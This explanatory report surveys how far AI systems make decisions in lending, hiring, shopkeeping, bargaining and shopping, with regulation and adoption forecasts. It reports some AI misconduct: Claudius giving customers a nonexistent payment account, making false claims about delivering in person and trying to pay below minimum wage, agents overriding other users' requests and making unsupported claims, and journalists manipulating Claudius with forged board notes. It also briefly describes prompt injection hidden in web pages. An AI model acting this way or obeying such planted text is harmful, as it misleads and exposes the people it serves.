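The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that 75% of firms were using AI, up from 58% in 2022. The survey included 118 firms, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. It is unusual because it also covered how much AI could decide in each use.

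According to The Stack, only one AI use in 50 involved fully autonomous decisions, and most uses were in areas where a mistake would have a small impact. Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI* reports that 55% of uses had at least some automated decision-making and that 24% "of those" were semi-autonomous. If "of those" is meant literally, about 13% of all uses were semi-autonomous (0.55 × 0.24).

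A semi-autonomous system makes a range of decisions by itself but needs human oversight for critical or ambiguous ones. The software used by the nurse's lender would probably be in this group, even though it decides 90% of applications without review. The 2% figure therefore understates how often software makes the final decision.

It also counts uses instead of decisions. Imagine a bank with 50 uses of AI. One checks five million card payments a day and blocks suspicious ones without review. The other 49 each help staff with 2,000 decisions a day, or 98,000 in total. The one fully autonomous use is only 2% of the bank's uses but makes 98% of the decisions.

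The survey is now two years old, and foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, made up only 17% of the uses it recorded. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* still relies on the 2024 adoption figure and says the FCA and the Bank are doing further survey work.

More recent figures for agents are much higher but harder to interpret. CIO Dive reports a June 2026 study by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed AI agents and 93% of those, or about 58% of all financial firms in the study, gave the agents autonomy. This figure isn't comparable with the Bank's 2%, because an agent could have autonomy to look up an account balance and still need permission to move money.

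Nearly half of the firms using AI in the British survey by the Bank and the FCA also said they only partly understood the AI they used. One reason is that outside companies supply a third of the uses, double the share in 2022. The three largest suppliers of models accounted for 44% of all those named. If many lenders buy the same model, they may all turn down the same people, so a customer wrongly rejected by one lender may be unable to borrow from another.

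### Sorting job applicants

For years, employers have used software to sort job applications. In *Hidden Workers* (2021), a Harvard Business School and Accenture study, Fuller, Raman and colleagues found that more than 90% of the employers they surveyed used recruiting software to filter or rank candidates. Much of this software applied simple rules, such as screening out anyone with a long gap in their work history. The study also found that 88% of employers agreed that their process rejected qualified candidates because they didn't match the exact criteria in the job description.

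It is much harder to find out how often software rejects someone without review, partly because ranking can have the same effect as rejection. For example, software may rank all 400 applicants for a job and reject none. A recruiter who has time to read only 40 applications reads the top 40, hires the person ranked ninth and clicks a button to turn down the rest. The records show that she rejected 399 people, but the software effectively rejected 360 of them, because she never opened their applications. Her employer could still honestly say in a survey that its AI doesn't reject anyone.

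The software company Workday told a California court that employers rejected about 1.1 billion job applications using its software during the period at issue in a lawsuit. That total doesn't show how many of the applications a person read, and Workday denies that its software makes hiring decisions. Derek Mobley, who had applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs, brought the lawsuit, alleging that Workday's screening tools discriminated against him. In May 2025 a judge let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40.

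### Can AI run a shop?

Running a shop is a good test of the range of decisions an AI agent can handle. Unlike lending or hiring software, which makes the same kind of decision repeatedly, a shopkeeper has to make many kinds, from what to stock to how to deal with a thief.

In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was mainly a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Claude, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI, provided the physical labour and secretly acted as the wholesaler.

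Claudius lost money. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and sold metal cubes at a loss. When an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense because almost all the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also once claimed that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

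The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), went better. Newer models ran the shop, with better tools for research and tracking customers, and Claudius could always see what it had paid for an item. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price.

Adding an AI manager helped much less. The manager, "Seymour Cash", was meant to impose discipline, and discounts fell by about 80%. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects the shop may have started making money in spite of Seymour. The two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses.

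People kept some important decisions for themselves. Claudius could set prices without review, but it had no access to a payment system, so it had to ask a person before buying anything. Staff stepped in when it tried to hire a security officer for less than the minimum wage and when it was about to agree to an onion contract that would have broken a 1958 law.

Less friendly customers did more damage. Anthropic let journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* test the shop, and nearly 70 took part, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). They twice persuaded Claudius to cut every price to zero, the second time with forged notes from a board meeting. The shop gave away a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red. Few real shops have customers this determined, although most shopkeepers would not have believed the forged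 notes.

#### A real shop with real staff

Andon Labs has since given AI far more to manage. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Luna posted job adverts, interviewed people and hired staff. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna also controls stock, prices and suppliers.

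The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reports that by September it was losing money, though its employees seemed content. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays the account of a reporter who found no customers and nothing useful for sale. Many new shops with human managers also lose money in their first six months, and there is no similar human-managed shop to compare Andon Market with.

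Luna's mistakes show its limits better than its losses do. In August, it recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it wrote, and someone had to remind it, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people then reviewed the decision and carried it out. Luna therefore had the second level of authority, although it became known as the first AI manager to fire a human worker and the headlines suggested the fifth level.

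A café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm has had similar trouble with its AI manager, which ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). When staff pointed this out, it suggested using the high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. The baristas put the AI's oddest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". These mistakes cost little, but they come from not knowing what equipment and supplies the café has, and a better model alone may not fix that.

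### Agents that bargain for people

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude trade their belongings in an experiment described in the company's *Project Deal* (2026). Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person's agent had a budget of $100, and the agents posted adverts, haggled and closed deals without checking with anyone. They agreed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the actual goods.

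Participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But the agents made some odd choices, such as buying one user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

The researchers also ran the market three more times without exchanging any goods. In two of these runs, they randomly gave some people Opus, Anthropic's best model at the time, and others the smaller Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so the stronger model improved each deal by around 12% or 13%. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

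People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice, and rated their deals as fair as everyone else rated theirs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred Haiku. If people had no preference, a split at least this favourable to Opus would still come up about one time in six. A shopper who can easily spot a high price would still find it hard to tell that a better agent would have got it down by another two dollars.

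*Project Deal* gave researchers little information about how well its agents understood people's tastes. Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Swap* (2026), was designed to measure this. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade on their behalf. Each person also ranked ten books so that the researchers could compare that ranking with the agent's.

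The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, which Anthropic calls surprisingly good for such a short chat. Random guessing would get 50%. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the typical agent got about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 for guessing. That is accurate enough for choosing a free summer book, but few people would want an agent with that record to choose a flat.

The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. When the researchers re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions. The people in both experiments worked for the company that made the agents, and they were trading with colleagues who had no reason to cheat them.

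#### When each person has an agent

Sharing is harder for AI agents than trading. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on everyday tasks with simulated users, such as paying for a group food order from shared money. In all four settings, groups did worse when each person had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about what other people wanted.

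A simple rule that stopped agents from placing a food order until they had read their messages fixed more failed orders than rerunning them did. Similarly, in *Project Vend*, a compulsory check helped more than a second agent did.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) classifies markets of AI agents by whether people designed them or they emerged on their own, and by how far their effects can spread into the ordinary economy. Anthropic designed its book market, and the worst likely outcome was that someone would get a novel they didn't want. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, expect a wider agent economy to emerge without much design and to be closely connected to the ordinary economy.

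### How much shopping goes through AI

Personal agents that can spend money are now on sale. OpenAI's Dots can make purchases through any accounts their users connect. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, December 2026). Meta's rival agent, Muse, had more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada by late October (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). Having an account doesn't mean using it to buy things, though, and people may be happy for an agent to find a hotel long before they let it pay for one.

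A shopping agent that fills a basket and waits for its user to confirm the order is at the third level of authority. An agent that orders the usual dog food and sends a receipt is at the fourth, as long as the user reads the receipt and can still cancel.

The best independent evidence on AI's share of shopping predates these products. Kaiser and Schulze (2025) found in *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* that ChatGPT sent 973 shopping sites about 0.2% of their visits between August 2024 and July 2025. Even a tenfold increase since then would bring that share to only about 2%. A person presumably still chose whether to buy in nearly all of those visits, so AI must have completed a much smaller share of purchases.

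Referral data miss some of AI's influence, because someone who asks a chatbot which pram to buy and then types in the shop's address isn't counted as a referral.

Figures for the Christmas shopping season need particular care, because many come from companies that sell software to retailers and describe growth instead of share. Adobe, for example, reported that AI-referred visits to American retail sites on Black Friday 2025 were up 805% on the year before. A ninefold rise would take a share of 0.2% to only 1.8%.

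### What limits the authority of AI

#### Liability and fraud

Nearly every American state has adopted a version of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 under which two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody reviewed what they did. A deal between two agents over a snowboard may well be binding. Anthropic's claim after *Project Deal* that legal frameworks for AI that transacts for people "simply don't exist yet" is therefore too strong for contracts.

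It is less clear who pays for an AI's mistakes. Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible when its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a refund. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate the customer. Firms that expect to pay for their software's mistakes have a good reason to keep a person involved in large decisions.

Blame is harder to assign when many AI agents contribute to the harm. If a dozen landlords' agents respond to one another and rents rise, no single agent may have done anything wrong. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, asks whether a person harmed in this way could reach anyone with the authority to put it right. At the moment, a tenant would probably struggle even to find out which agents were involved.

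Fraud is a more immediate problem. A few journalists put some effort into forging the board notes that fooled Claudius, but a criminal could send the same forgery to a million shopping agents at once. Attackers can also use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page for an agent to read. A person will ignore "send your card details to this address" in the middle of a recipe, but an agent may treat it as part of its task.

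#### Payment rules

European payment rules make it hard for an agent to buy much by itself. For most online card payments, the customer has to prove who they are in two ways, such as with a fingerprint and a phone, and the approval applies only to that amount and that seller. An agent can do everything up to the last step, but its user has to approve the payment. This keeps most such purchases at the third level. There are exceptions for some small payments and for sellers the customer has marked as trusted, so agents could be buying groceries on their own well before they can do the same with sofas.

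American rules deal with problems more after they happen. Federal law limits people's losses when someone takes money from their account without permission. But if a man gives an agent his bank details and it buys the wrong flights, his bank may reasonably say he authorised the purchase. Until banks and courts settle such cases, cautious users have good reason to set a low spending limit.

#### Laws on automated decisions

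Since May 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Automatically refusing an online loan or job application can count. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, people can still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

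Lenders used to be able to avoid this easily, because the credit bureau could argue that it only produced a score and the lender could argue that its staff made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. As with California's new rules, whether the ruling applies depends on what happens in practice.

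The United Kingdom, by contrast, has loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the strictest limits apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For other decisions, people keep the right to an explanation and a human review.

The EU's AI Act adds a duty of human oversight for high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness or filter job applications. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and they must be aware of automation bias. But the Act doesn't generally require anyone to approve each decision, so a lender could leave 900 of its 1,000 applications to software as long as competent staff monitor how it performs.

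This duty was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027 for uses like these, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. European banks and employers may therefore not be following it yet. People in the EU who are rejected by software can already rely on Article 22, which is older and narrower.

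Any rule that requires real review also takes up people's attention, which Wilmers and colleagues found to be the bottleneck for agents' output at Anthropic. The recruiter for the job with 400 applicants would need 18 hours to read the 360 applications she never opened, at three minutes each. An employer with 50 such vacancies would need 900 hours, or more than five months of one person's full-time work.

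## Forecasts from adoption trends and expert panels

If AI use at work keeps growing as it did from late 2024 to May 2026, AI will assist about 18% of American working hours in 2030 and half of them around 2035. A large panel of experts also forecast 18% for 2030. But the latest survey reading moves the date for half of all hours about ten years later. Neither forecast covers how many decisions AI will make.

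### An S-shaped curve

New technologies often spread slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again once most people who have a use for them already use them. On a chart, the line looks like a stretched S. The simplest version is the logistic curve, in which the odds grow at a constant rate. If s is the share of working hours that AI assists:

Odds = s ÷ (1 − s)

In November 2024, AI assisted 4.1% of American working hours, so the odds were 0.041 ÷ 0.959, or about 0.043. In other words, people worked 4.3 hours with AI for every 100 hours without it. By May 2026, AI assisted 6.3% of hours, or 6.7 for every 100 without it. The yearly growth rate is the change in the natural logarithm of the odds, divided by the 1.5 years between the two surveys:

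(ln 0.0672 − ln 0.0428) ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.30

At that rate the odds grow by about 35% a year. Four years later, in May 2030, they would be:

0.0672 × e^(0.30 × 4) ≈ 0.22

Odds of 0.22 mean about 18% of all hours (0.22 ÷ 1.22). The odds reach 1, or half of all hours, in 2035, about nine years after May 2026.

On this curve, the share of assisted hours was rising by about 1.8 percentage points a year in May 2026 and would be rising by 7.5 points a year in 2035. Most of the forecast therefore depends on an acceleration that hasn't happened yet.

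### Two readings are not enough

According to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, AI assisted 5.3% of working hours in August 2026, down from 6.3% in May. The share of workers using generative AI for their jobs fell from 45.2% to 40.5%.

With the August reading in place of the May one, the odds have grown by only 0.15 a year since November 2024. Other pairs of readings give very different results again. AI CERTs, a certification company, quotes a St. Louis Fed figure of 5.7% for August 2025, which gives more pairs to compare:

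| Readings used | Yearly growth in the odds | Share in May 2030 | Half of all hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 (4.1%) and August 2025 (5.7%) | 0.46 | 35% | 2031 |
| November 2024 (4.1%) and May 2026 (6.3%) | 0.30 | 18% | 2035 |
| November 2024 (4.1%) and August 2026 (5.3%) | 0.15 | 9% | 2045 |
| August 2025 (5.7%) and August 2026 (5.3%) | −0.08 | 4% | Never |

The projection also depends on the date of the first reading. The FRED Blog describes the rise from 4.1% to 6.3% as starting around the third quarter of 2024. If the first reading is from August 2024 instead of November, the rise took three months longer, and AI would reach half of all hours in 2036 instead of 2035.

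The fall in August is hard to interpret. About 3,500 workers answer each round of the survey, so chance alone should rarely move the adoption rate by more than two or three percentage points between rounds, and it fell by almost five. Summer may have contributed, since teachers and many office workers are on holiday. Bick and colleagues also recorded a small dip in time savings in the third quarter of 2025, from 1.81% to 1.75% of hours, before growth resumed. But a seasonal effect can't explain why assisted hours were lower in August 2026 than in August 2025.

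Overall adoption, which includes use at home, has also slowed. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reported that the share of adults using generative AI rose by 10 points in a year, to 54.6% in August 2025. Over the next year it rose by only 6.2 points, to 60.8%. Growth on a logistic curve slows after the halfway point, but not by this much. The log-odds of adoption rose by 0.40 in the first year and 0.25 in the second, whereas on a logistic curve they would rise by the same amount each year.

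Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of American adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, according to polling by the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos. A logistic curve through those two points would reach half of all adults by spring 2027.

The two surveys can both be right, because the poll includes personal use and because existing users can use AI more often even when few new people start. Still, the poll alone would suggest that AI will be everywhere within a year, while the last two August readings of assisted hours alone would suggest that growth has stalled. Growth in assisted hours is probably slower than the rise to May 2026 suggested, but another year of readings could easily change that conclusion.

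#### How high can the curve go?

The calculation also assumes that AI could eventually help with every hour of work. That seems unlikely, because no worker in the task survey used AI to drive a truck or present a menu. Bick and colleagues also found that even in occupations and tasks where people use generative AI, fewer than half of workers usually do.

To give the curve a lower ceiling, c, the formula compares the assisted share with the room left below the ceiling, s ÷ (c − s). Using the readings for November 2024 and May 2026:

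| Ceiling on assisted hours | Share in May 2030 | Half of all hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18% | 2035 |
| 60% | 17% | 2038 |
| 20% | 14% | Never |

The ceiling makes little difference to the forecast for 2030 but a big difference to later ones. Forecasters can't tell from early data where the ceiling is, because the three curves look almost the same while the share is small. The ceiling can also move. If robots start waiting on tables, or privacy rules change so that medical secretaries can use AI on patients' records, a curve that was levelling off could start rising again.

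### What the experts expected

A forecaster who knows that a recession or better models are coming can adjust for that instead of just extending the past trend. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict things, began regularly surveying the same large group of people about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds.

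The panel has 339 experts, of whom 119 work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry and 68 are economists. The institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters, most of whom finished in the top 2% of a US government forecasting tournament, and to about 1,400 members of the public. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote out their reasons, so their answers are more considered than those in most polls.

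The median expert predicted that generative AI would assist 4% of American working hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. The public's median forecast for 2030 was 10%. The institute also asked each expert for a low forecast, which the expert thought the outcome had a 75% chance of exceeding. The median low forecast for 2030 was 9%.

The median expert on the panel also expected 15% of adults to use AI for companionship or emotional support at least once a day by 2030, up from 6%.

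#### The wrong starting point

The panel's 18% forecast is not independent support for the S-curve, because the two start from different estimates of AI use in late 2024. The institute told the panel that AI assisted 2% of working hours then, a figure from an early version of the survey paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and the S-curve starts from the midpoint of that range, 4.1%. The experts were therefore predicting a ninefold rise, while the S-curve reaches 18% with a rise of a little over fourfold.

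This also makes the forecasts hard to score. The experts' median forecast for 2025 was 4%, which seems too low, since the survey found 5.7% in August of that year. But they expected the share to double from the 2% they had been given, and that growth rate seems too high, since the share rose by only about 40% under the current method, from 4.1% to 5.7%.

Growth is probably the fairer test, because the institute got the starting point wrong. The experts expected the share to quadruple by 2027, but by August 2026 it had risen by less than a third. Its log-odds would have to rise by 0.32 a year to get from August's 5.3% to 18% by the end of 2030, about twice their average rate since November 2024. If they keep rising at that average rate, the share will be just under 10% at the end of 2030, which would match the public's forecast and be slightly above the experts' low one.

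The range of 1.6% to 6.6% also makes the S-curve forecast less certain. If the true share was half the published one in both November 2024 and May 2026, the growth rate would hardly change, but AI would assist half of all hours in 2038 instead of 2035.

#### Have they changed their minds?

The experts now expect AI to matter more than they did before. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from its first round about where AI will stand by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technologies, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's average barely changed.

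These revisions are small given how much AI improved over the period. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their original answer. The update covered AI's overall importance but not assisted hours, so the 18% figure still dates from 2025. A panel that raised its view of AI's importance might also raise that figure, or lower it after seeing how slowly assisted hours have grown.

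### The argument over three scenarios

In one of the panel's most quoted results, experts gave "rapid" AI progress by the end of 2030 a 23% chance and "slow" progress a 28% chance. Critics objected to both the scenarios and the percentages.

The slow scenario includes a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take a person eight hours, and handle clearly defined tasks of up to an hour as well as a competent assistant. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expected AI to stay roughly as it was in 2025 had no matching scenario to choose. The label "slow" might also have led people to think of this much progress as the least that could happen.

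A co-author of the study, writing in a personal capacity, replied that panellists were asked which scenario would match best, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Some panellists apparently thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, which suggests that people disagreed about the present as well as the future. The scenarios also described what AI could do, whether or not anyone used it.

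The criticism of the percentages was more serious. The institute had asked panellists what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, then reported the average answer as the probability of that scenario. A panellist who is almost certain that 30% of her colleagues will choose "slow" answers 30%, and so does a colleague for whom 30% is only a best guess. Neither has given a probability that progress will be slow, just as a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't give her a 55% chance of winning the election.

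In December 2025 the institute accepted this point and corrected the report, which had given a 23% chance of rapid progress. The report now states that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

The error doesn't affect the forecasts of assisted hours, because forecasters estimated that quantity directly. But the 23% should no longer count as evidence about how likely rapid progress is.

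### When will AI beat most professionals?

In the same spring 2026 round, the institute asked about a much more demanding milestone. To meet it, an AI system on sale to the public would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. The system is compared with professionals in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise if people get better at their jobs with AI's help.

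The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this would happen, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The panel's dates assume that the milestone comes this century, and quoting them without that condition makes it seem closer than the panel expects. The panel gives an 80% chance that the milestone comes this century and, if it does, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050, so the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, which puts the panel's even-odds date in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying the medians of two separate questions.

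The panel's record gives some reason to expect the milestone sooner. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, years earlier than the median expert had predicted. The test had only 15 problems, and earlier models had together solved three, so the jump to five was less dramatic than the percentages suggest.

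In the spring round, the experts predicted the length of software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The experts have underestimated how fast AI improves at programming, but they seem to have overestimated how fast workers would increase the share of their time spent using it. These results come from a handful of questions, but they are compatible, since a company can release a better model in an afternoon while a medical secretary may wait years for permission to use it. A forecast of when AI will be able to do a job is therefore a poor guide to when people will use it for that job, and an even poorer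 one to when they will stop checking its work.

### Firms' plans for the next six months

Firms know more about their own plans to use AI than any expert panel does. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI now and whether they will within six months, so their stated plans can be checked against later answers.

So far, firms' expectations about their own AI use have been about right. Allen reports that at the beginning of 2025, around 9% of American firms expected to be using AI within six months, and that adoption at the end of June was in line with that. At the end of the year, after the Bureau widened the question to any business function, more than 20% expected to use AI in the first half of 2026. Adoption was 19.8% in April and 24.6% by early October. A steady rise between those dates would put it at about 22% at the end of June.

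This record is less impressive than it looks. Firms that already use AI presumably expect to continue, so most of the 9% were probably already users. Adoption rose by 3.9 points in the year to September 2025, from about 5.7%, which suggests it was close to 7% in January. Adding half a year's growth to that would also have given a forecast of about 9% for June.

The predicted total can also be accurate when many firms are wrong about their own future use. Suppose that out of 100 firms, seven use AI and two more plan to start. If those two never start and two others do without having planned to, the total is still nine, as predicted, even though four firms did not do what they had expected.

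The answers are useful mainly for short-range forecasts of how many firms use AI at all. They wouldn't show whether a firm that used AI to write adverts in January was letting it buy the advertising space in June. Six months is also too short to test a forecast for 2030, because almost any method looks accurate when the true figure moves by only two percentage points.

### What Anthropic's staff and the public expect

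People who build AI expect far more from it than the public does. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, put mostly the same questions to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees in August 2026. The two groups had similar views of what AI could do at the time, but not of what it would be able to do by 2030:

| | American public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
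| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working hours they expect AI to be able to do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
| Of those who use AI at work, say a suitable task takes a quarter of the time or less | 26% | 59% |

For the rows about work, the public figures cover only people with jobs.

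The two groups disagree in the first row, where both are predicting the same event. They may not disagree in the second and third, because each person answered about their own job, and many Anthropic employees write software, which AI already does well. AI may be able to do 75% of an Anthropic engineer's work in 2030 and 28% of the average American's, in which case both groups would be right.

The workers' 28% also can't be compared directly with the expert panel's 18%, because the workers were estimating how much work AI could do, while the panel was forecasting how much of people's working time would involve AI. If AI could do 28% of the work but employers used it for only half of that, AI would do 14% of the work.

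Sacher and colleagues put each person's answers into Anthropic's model of the economy to calculate the growth those answers implied for 2030. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives median annual growth of 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. An economy would double in about 13 years at the first rate and about four and a half years at the second.

Beliefs about how much time AI saves contribute more to that gap than any other factor. Staff are more than twice as likely as other users to report that AI makes a suitable task at least four times faster. Those tasks can't be typical, because the average American user does in an hour with AI what would otherwise take about 80 minutes. Someone who assumes that AI speeds up all her work as much as the task it helps with most will expect far too much growth.

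In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues take this to mean that the groups have had different experiences of AI, rather than that they have different theories of how the labour market works.

That experience could make the staff better forecasters, since they see new models early and already work with agents all day. But they also work for a company that benefits from high expectations, and people who doubted that AI would change much were probably less likely to apply there. The expert panel's record suggests that the staff's forecasts of what AI will be able to do deserve more trust than their forecasts of how fast everyone else will use it.

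### More AI at work, but who decides?

None of these forecasts covers who makes decisions. If everyone used AI to draft and research and then read the results carefully, the share of assisted hours could reach 60% while people still made every decision.

It could even fall as AI takes over more decisions. Suppose an insurer's staff settle 1,000 claims a week, 700 of them small. Each claim takes 24 minutes, so the work adds up to 400 hours. Staff use AI for 60% of their time on small claims, mostly to summarise documents, and for 25% of their time on large ones. The insurer then lets an agent settle the small claims without review:

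| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hours staff spend on claims | 400 | 120 |
| Of those, hours with AI | 198 | 30 |
| Assisted share of hours | 50% | 25% |
| Claims AI settles without review | None | 70% |

A survey of the staff would show their AI use falling by half just as AI began to make most of the decisions. The August fall in assisted hours probably has a more ordinary cause, because so few workers use agents this way. But if people hand over more whole tasks, assisted hours will become a less accurate measure of AI's role.

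The Forecasting Research Institute came closest to this subject when it asked its expert panel and the public whether AI will make people better or worse at difficult decisions over the next 20 years. Of the experts, 58% expected people to get better, while 37% of the public expected them to get better and 39% expected them to get worse. Both answers imply that people will still make at least some of these decisions themselves.

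#### Gartner's 15%

In 2024, the consultancy Gartner predicted that AI agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously by 2028, up from none in 2024. In 2025, it predicted that agents would "augment or automate" half of all business decisions by 2027.

The two forecasts are so far apart because they count different things. A decision is "augmented" even if AI only gives advice that a manager is free to ignore, so the 50% covers authority levels one through five. It is not a forecast of the share of decisions AI will make. The 15% should cover only levels four and five, where the agent acts before anyone reviews the decision.

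Gartner's 15% figure is closer to the share test, but its announcement gave no method for counting decisions. The starting figure of zero is plausible only for the newest kind of agent, since older software was already trading shares and rejecting loan applications in 2024. The forecast also counts decisions of every size together. An agent that sorts an office manager's email into folders could by itself raise AI's share of her office's decisions above 15%, while she still decides whom to hire and what to buy.

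Gartner's forecast is best read as an informed guess that agents will become common in office work. Nobody will be able to check it in 2028 unless Gartner first defines what counts as a decision. A forecast about one kind of decision, such as the share of small insurance claims that software settles without review, would be much easier to check.

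## Forecasts from AI capabilities, competition and economic models

A forecast of when AI will make most decisions of some kind depends on when AI can make those decisions well and how long people then take to let it. Suppose that by 2028 AI can decide which insurance claims to pay as well as an experienced claims handler. AI will make most of these decisions by 2031 if most insurers hand them over within three years, but not until 2043 if they take 15 years.

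Two forecasters can therefore agree completely about the technology and still give dates 12 years apart. NPR's *A new Anthropic model* (2026) quotes Anton Korinek, an economist at Anthropic, making the same point about growth. He says AI that can do amazing things has no economic impact if nobody uses it.

The two parts overlap a little. Insurers can prepare before AI is good enough, and better AI could shorten the delay by doing some of the preparation. The delay can be negative, since people sometimes hand over decisions that AI still makes badly. For example, the café in Stockholm let its AI manager order eggs when it could not yet keep track of whether the café had a stove.

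### Tasks as long as a working week

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of what AI agents can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has the model try the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the AI works, so a model with a five-hour horizon might take 20 minutes to finish a task that takes people five hours.

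The horizon has grown quickly. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) puts it at 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

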